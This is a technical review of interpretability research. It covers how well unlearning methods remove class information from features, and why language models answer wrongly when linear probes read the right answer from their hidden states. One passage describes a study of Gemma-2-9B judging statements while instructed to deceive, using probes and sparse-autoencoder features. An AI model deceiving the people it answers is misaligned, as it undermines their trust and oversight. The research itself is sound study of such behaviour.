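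Pseudo-labelling relabels each forgotten image with whichever remaining class the original network ranked most likely, and DUCK moves the image's features towards the nearest wrong class average. Neither method changed the features much. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on forgotten images, severely damaged the features. Every method left the network more similar to the original than to the retrained one.

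That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights while a retrained one starts from new random weights, which accounts for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues could not measure how much because they had no second retrained network to compare. Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks and found that, on images of a forgotten CIFAR-10 class, pairs of them had an average similarity of 0.80, while none of the seven unlearning methods exceeded 0.63. The mismatch is therefore larger than chance differences between training runs would produce.

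But low similarity doesn't mean the class is still recognisable. SCRUB had a similarity of only 0.52, but its probe accuracy was 46.0%, almost the same as the retrained network's 45.1%. POUR-P, a method designed to act on the features, had a similarity of 0.63 and a probe accuracy of 83.4%. The two measures rank these methods in opposite orders, and the probe is more relevant if the concern is recognition.

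Probe accuracy also does not fully predict whether forgetting will last. Networks from two of the methods relearned the class sooner than retrained networks did, but networks from a third method, Amnesiac, did not relearn it within the time allowed, despite a probe accuracy of 74.7%.

### Methods that act on the features

How low the probe's accuracy should go depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Cai and colleagues distinguish removing the data's influence from deleting the knowledge. Retraining without the data achieves the first but often not the second. Suppose a face recognition service deletes a person's data but still supplies features to its customers. A customer with photographs of that person could train a classifier on those features to recognise them, even if the service had retrained its network.

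COLA, Jeon and colleagues' method, aims to match retraining. It first pulls the features of each remaining class into a tight cluster, without using any forgotten images. This tends to move the forgotten class's features into those clusters. COLA then trains the whole network on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 its test accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for the retrained network. The same researchers designed both COLA and the index on which it does best, so a test with someone else's probe would be stronger evidence.

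Gao and colleagues replace each output row with the current average features of its class, so that training can't just rotate the row away from those features. The results depend on the method they combine this with. With UNSIR, which disrupts the forgotten class with artificial noise and then repairs the rest, probe accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for the retrained network, and accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%. With random labelling, the network's own outputs still identified the class 80.7% of the time. Probe accuracy was below the retrained network's in only 19 of their 30 comparisons, although Gao and colleagues write that their approach achieves this consistently.

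Freezing the output layer also forces an unlearning method to change the features. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) uses this as a test, and one rival method does much worse when the layer is frozen. But passing the test doesn't show that the features have lost information about the class, because shifting all of that class's features in the same way can also lower its logit.

Cai and colleagues go beyond retraining by editing the features before the service releases them. They first discard the directions that the output layer ignores. They then give each input that the network assigns to a forgotten class a random remaining class k as its target. In the version that stores statistics for every class, called ERASE-M, the feature z becomes

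μ_k + Γ(z − μ_c),

where μ_c and μ_k are the two class averages and the matrix Γ reshapes the spread of class c to match that of class k. With a single feature, if class c has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and class k has 1 and 1, a value of 7 becomes 2. A last small step makes sure that the output layer predicts class k.

LEACE matches only the averages, which is not enough to remove the forgotten classes from the features. Over 21 combinations of network, dataset and number of forgotten classes, a linear probe still had 22.8% accuracy on the forgotten classes after LEACE, and a small nonlinear network had 71.0%. After ERASE-M, both scored below 0.1%. On retrained networks, they scored 78.4% and 80.9%, but in 12 of the 21 combinations the "retrained" network reused frozen pre-trained features, so retraining could not have changed them.

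The edit protects only the released features. The weights stay the same, so it offers nothing if the network itself is public.

### Generative models

Retraining a large language model to check a single deletion is usually too expensive. Researchers can instead test deletion on facts about invented people. A model that was never trained on those facts could only guess at them, so chance accuracy can serve as the baseline.

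Deliberate removal, like unintended forgetting, can be reversible. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that image generators can regain an erased concept after fine-tuning on pictures that seem unrelated to it. For language models, Cai and colleagues point to ELM, an unlearning method whose developers use linear probes on the internal layers to look for erased knowledge. A low probe score is weaker evidence of removal in a language model than in an image classifier, because the prompt may fail to retrieve a fact that the weights still store.

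## Why do language models answer wrongly when their hidden states hold the right answer?

A language model can answer wrongly even when a probe on its hidden states picks the right answer, and this happens in models not trained to forget anything. One cause is that the output layer gives little weight to a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in the hidden states. Some models also favour certain answer words regardless of the question. Part of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can also arise because the probe learns from labelled examples that the model never had.

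### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. Give every plausible answer to a question a score, and form all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

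The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They then scored the answers using both the model's hidden states and its outputs. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. One external score was the probability that the model would generate that answer. Another was the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

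One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The two correct candidate answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probabilities of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" probabilities five, and the probe all eight.

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, but K was higher with the probe for every model and type of question.

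For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure is 7.2% if we count only the questions where the true answer also had an output probability below 1%. This is unlikely to be luck, because the probe ranked the true answer first in about one in six of the questions with no correct sample. A random ranking would do that well only if there were about five wrong candidates per question, and a thousand samples should produce many more.

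Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, much as Orgad and colleagues had done earlier with 30. This raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

These results show that the models can recognise some facts they don't recall. The probe uses a hidden state computed after someone has supplied a candidate answer, whereas the model has to produce the answer from the question alone. The right answer may therefore be missing from the hidden state when the model begins its wrong answer, as it may be when a prompt fails to retrieve a stored fact. The fairest measure of the feature-output gap compares the probe with the "True" probabilities, since both use the question and the candidate. These probabilities were the best external score in every case, so the 40% is the gap between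 them and the probe.

### Right answers along one direction, predictions along another

Multiple-choice questions remove the need for recall, because the options are in the prompt. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden state. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, uses both probes to correct the model, and they applied it at six layers.

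| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, own answer | Knowledge probe | After KAPPA | Qwen2.5 7B, own answer | Knowledge probe | After KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 58.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| BBQ-Religion | 67.6% | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 50.3% | 49.2% |

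On four of five tests of factual knowledge, the probe was at most 0.2 points better than the model, and sometimes slightly worse. This fits the idea that the facts in Gekhman and colleagues' study were hard to recall. When the right answer is in the prompt, the models' answers seem to reflect most of what a probe can find.

Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a small subspace of the hidden states. Park and colleagues found that the average angle between the two probes' subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and nearly 90° in later ones, where random subspaces would give about the same angle. Across eight benchmarks, larger angles went with larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though with so few benchmarks the second figure could be due to chance. Some of this correlation also comes from how the probes are trained. When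 a model answers wrongly more often, the two probes' training labels differ more, so their weight vectors should differ more in direction.

KAPPA moves the hidden state as little as possible until the prediction probe gives the same scores as the knowledge probe. With the constants left out,

h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀ W_pred)⁻¹ (W_knowᵀ h − W_predᵀ h),

where the columns of W_know and W_pred are the two probes' weight vectors. Suppose a hidden state is (2, −1), the prediction probe uses only the first coordinate, and the knowledge probe uses only the second. The model is inclined towards an option (score 2) that the knowledge probe rejects (score −1). KAPPA changes the state to (−1, −1), which lowers the prediction score to −1 and leaves the knowledge score alone.

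On TruthfulQA, this closed most of the gap for Llama but only about a quarter of it for Qwen. The improvement shows that changes along the prediction directions affect the output, but it doesn't prove that the model had the right answer. KAPPA writes the knowledge probe's choice into the hidden state, so it would pass on that choice just as well if the probe, rather than the model, had computed the answer.

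At the layers where KAPPA acts, those directions lie 65° to 70° from the output layer's rows for the answer symbols, so the later layers must convert the change into a choice of symbol. KAPPA also slightly raised the accuracy of Qwen's free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions, from 41.7% to 44.2%.

Probes trained on one benchmark often failed to help on another. The pairs of benchmarks where they did help seem to require similar skills. For example, probes from TruthfulQA brought Llama's answers on BBQ-Age 5.7 points closer to agreement with the knowledge probe. These results give little evidence of one general direction for "the right answer".

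*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that, in five sizes of Pythia, a probe on the full hidden state increasingly outperformed a probe limited to the directions that most affect the output as training progressed. This could mean that more information built up outside those directions, but the paper warns that restricting a probe can change its performance for other reasons.

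### Separating position from direction

A transformer computes a hidden state at every token but predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state. Information can therefore go unused because it never reaches the last position, or because it is represented there in a direction that the output layer gives little weight. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much information was lost in each way in *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*.

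In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B saw four video frames at a time and judged whether the scene was abnormal, for example because it showed violence. The model's score for a clip is the logit of "Abnormal" minus the logit of "Normal", which depends only on the last hidden state's component along a single direction. The experiment compared this score with scores from the best linear direction in that same state and from the best linear direction in the states at all positions together.

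| What the classifier uses | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All positions, best direction | 0.9646 |
| Last position, best direction | 0.9588 |
| Last position, the model's own direction | 0.7286 |

Average precision is 1 when every abnormal frame ranks above every normal one. The whole gap splits into a part for position and a part for direction:

0.2360 = 0.0058 + 0.2302.

The difference in direction accounts for 97.5% of the gap in average precision. The best direction was 76.2° away from the model's own. The share was above 96% in all five combinations of model and dataset, with models including Gemma-4-12B and InternVL3.5-8B. Average precision depends only on the clips' ranking, so a constant preference for the word "Normal" cannot explain any of the gap.

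The split has two weaknesses. Huang and colleagues compressed the states from all positions so that they could handle them at once, which may have discarded information and made the position part look smaller. They also fitted the best directions with a label for every frame. A probe trained with only one label per video scored 0.8756, so over a third of the direction part depends on having frame-level labels.

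They then followed the model's own direction through the layers. The separation between normal and abnormal clips along this direction more than tripled at the attention step of block 20 of 32. They interpret this as information arriving from other positions, but the step probably redirected information that was already at the last position. In their own measurements, the last position was never more than 1.35 points behind all positions together, even after the first few layers.

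Training small additions to the attention weights in blocks 20 and 21, with the output layer frozen, raised average precision to 0.8302. The cosine similarity between the best direction and the model's own direction rose from 0.238 to 0.774. The same additions in blocks 5 and 6 hardly helped.

Position can matter more in other tasks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' states had little effect on the answer. The paper suggests that attention no longer carries information from them to the token used to produce the answer. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the object tokens, yet replacing their states could change the answer.

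### A preference for certain answers

If a model's logits are offset towards one answer word, its answers may not show what its hidden states distinguish. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) tested eight language models on engineering sketches, described in text by the type and numerical parameters of each shape. The models had to choose how two shapes relate from eight options, such as "parallel", "tangent" or no constraint. They were scored by macro-F1, which weights all eight options equally, and chance is 0.125.

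Probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own choices scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time, and OLMo-3-7B chose "no constraint" 68.4% of the time.

Liang and colleagues corrected for such preferences with content-free calibration, which estimates how much the model favours each label when the prompt contains no real question.

| | Before calibration | After calibration |
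|---|---|---|
| Models' own score | 0.028–0.344 | 0.142–0.380 |
| Gap between probe and model | 0.381–0.686 | 0.345–0.562 |

The preference for certain labels therefore explains some of the gap, but most of it remains. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score only from 0.089 to 0.138.

Token position may explain some of the rest. The probe used the averaged hidden states of the two shapes at a middle layer, while the model answered from the last token. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether a probe on the last token does equally well, so information about the relation may never have reached that token.

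Three of the models improved greatly, to between 0.64 and 0.70, after fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs. Fine-tuning can change the hidden states as well as how the model turns them into words, so the improvement doesn't show that the hidden states held the right answers beforehand.

The form of the question also matters. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models on questions whose prompts contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained a probe only on questions where the story and common sense agree, then tested it on 80 where the two conflict. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own "Yes" or "No" answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

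In another of their tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 when asked plainly whether one thing caused the other, but 0.988 when asked to choose between two arrows, labelled A and B, that pointed in opposite directions. Only the prompt changed, so the model's output layer can express the causal direction in at least one format.

The size of this gap is uncertain because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the labels in their main test partly depended on the format of the question. They built six stricter sets of 24 questions each to separate causation from association. Both the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's answers were right on every question in these sets. The researchers take this as support for their finding, but it means there was no gap on the best-controlled questions.

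### Do later layers override the right answer?

A model might compute the right answer in its middle layers and lose it before the output. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, looked for this in models that answer questions about images of documents. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a highlighted region was a title or whether an image contained a certain word. In all three models, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers, and it often used a layer before the last.

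They then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL 32B on each task. The output layer was trainable in every case.

| Task | Own answer | Best probe | After training layers 44–63 | After training layers 13–43 | After training all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0% | 92.8% | 68.6% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Reading a word | 54.4% | 79.8% | 54.4% | 70.0% | 68.1% |
| Parts of a page | 66.5% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
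| Reading a chart | 63.3% | 70.5% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 66.5% |

Training the upper layers together with the output layer made almost no difference, while training the middle layers helped on every task. This counts against the idea that the upper layers simply overwrite a right answer, because training them should then have helped. But the training consisted of fewer than 500 updates at a very low learning rate, and the upper layers might have improved with more training.

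The gaps between the probes and the model's answers are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions, because Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that a smaller Qwen model had got wrong, which removed 78% of the data. They also compared the model with the best-performing layer's probe.

Ding and Zhang checked for an override more directly by applying the logit lens at the depth where their probe succeeded. The lens gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, so the middle layers did not yet encode the right word in a form that the output layer could use. Their hidden states would have had to change direction first, which makes this a problem of alignment rather than later interference.

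Park and colleagues suggest a behavioural version of the same idea for the bias benchmarks, in which models may override what they have encoded because they tend to give a definite answer even when the right answer is that the question can't be settled. That would fit Llama's errors, but their experiments did not test it.

### When the probe works out the answer itself

The hidden states may contain only the pieces of information needed to work out an answer, and the probe may learn from its labels how to combine them. Tests with shuffled labels and control tasks don't rule this out, because a probe that has learned the real rule will pass them.

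The study of engineering sketches gives this objection the most support, because the relation between two shapes can be worked out from numbers in the prompt. Liang and colleagues trained the same probes on networks with random weights, which scored 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the pre-trained models. A set of decision trees scored 0.70 using only the numbers, without a language model. With only 400 examples, the probes scored 0.61 to 0.63 and the trees at most 0.48, so pre-training made the relations easier to learn, but this does not show that the hidden states already held the answer.

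In about half of the bias benchmarks' questions, the right choice is that the answer is undetermined. Llama made that choice 13% to 27% of the time, and the knowledge probe made it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe can learn how common this answer is from its training labels, whereas Llama answers without them. Some of the 29-point gap on BBQ-Age may therefore come from what the probe learned about the benchmark.

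The objection is much weaker for facts. Gekhman and colleagues made sure the probe's training data did not give away the answers to the test questions. If a linear classifier is trained on labels about one group of authors, it can't learn from them who wrote a book by someone outside that group. It could learn what a correct answer generally looks like in the hidden states, but the fact itself must come from the model.

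### Readable directions that hardly affect the answer

Interventions can test whether a model relies on the direction a probe finds, as amnesic probing did for BERT. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) ran such a test on six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one at least 99% of the time. By the same measure, the output of the 12-billion-parameter model started near chance and reached 91% only at the end of training. He and colleagues found a similar order in the first steps of training, with the probe improving before the output in every set of agreement prompts on which the probe had started near chance.

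Xun then added a small vector along the probe's direction and measured how far the right answer led its closest rival. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than random vectors would produce. It was harmful in four and helpful in one.

A push of fixed length may be too weak in a trained model, because the hidden states' size along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times. Xun answers that the effect stayed flat across the strengths tested. The near-perfect scores so early in training may also mean that the wording of the prompts reveals the label, in which case a probe could read it without the model having worked anything out.

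In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe's direction into smaller pieces. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B as features while the model, under instructions to deceive, judged statements true or false. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's choice. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

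Removing entries that were high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of entries that matched only the probe changed 6%, and removing random entries changed 1%. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave a smaller contrast, 10.5% against 5.9%. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so the removal pushed the model towards "False" and did not make it more accurate.

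The interventions in the study of causal questions are also hard to interpret. Ding and Zhang removed one direction from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at layer 27 of 28. This erased 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped, while removing a random direction erased less than 1%. But they had chosen the direction because it was the main difference between the hidden states of such pairs, so removing it was bound to make the outputs more alike. Pushing the hidden states along the direction changed accuracy by no more than 2.5 points.

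Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But at a layer so close to the output, the replacement state probably already contains its own answer, so the correction doesn't show that the original state held the right answer.

A model may still use information even if changing a single direction that encodes it doesn't affect the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction can't test whether a model needs the information, because a new probe may find it along others. Liang and colleagues found that pushing hidden states from one relation towards another rarely changed the model's answer, even though fine-tuning did. The models may depend on several directions that vary with context.

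A probe can find a clear sign of an error in a hidden state that doesn't contain the right answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted errors into the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Probes distinguished faulty from clean problems almost perfectly in all five model variants, with scores above 0.98 where chance is 0.5. Among the faulty problems, the same probes did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. When the models rewrote the faulty step, the probes flagged far fewer problems as faulty, but accuracy did not improve.

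### Larger and newer models

The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy doesn't reliably close as models get larger. On the questions that contradict common sense, Ding and Zhang found that probe accuracy rose from 96.9% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 100% in Qwen2.5-72B, while the models' answers stayed at or near chance. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues found a smaller gap in a larger model, with the knowledge probe and the model choosing the same option 60% of the time in Qwen3 4B and 76% in Qwen3 14B. But the probe was still 14 percentage points more accurate than the larger model.

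None of these studies tested the leading closed models, because probing requires hidden states that their developers don't release. The evidence comes from open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and much of it from models with fewer than 15 billion.

Most of the tests also require an immediate answer, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first. Qwen2.5 7B got 47.8% of the GSM8K problems right when it had to pick an option, and the knowledge probe got 50.3%. When the model answered in its own words, without options, it got 91.6%, presumably because it could work through the steps. For most of the problems it got right only this way, the model had not yet computed the answer when it had to pick an option, so a better output layer could not have read the answer from the hidden state.
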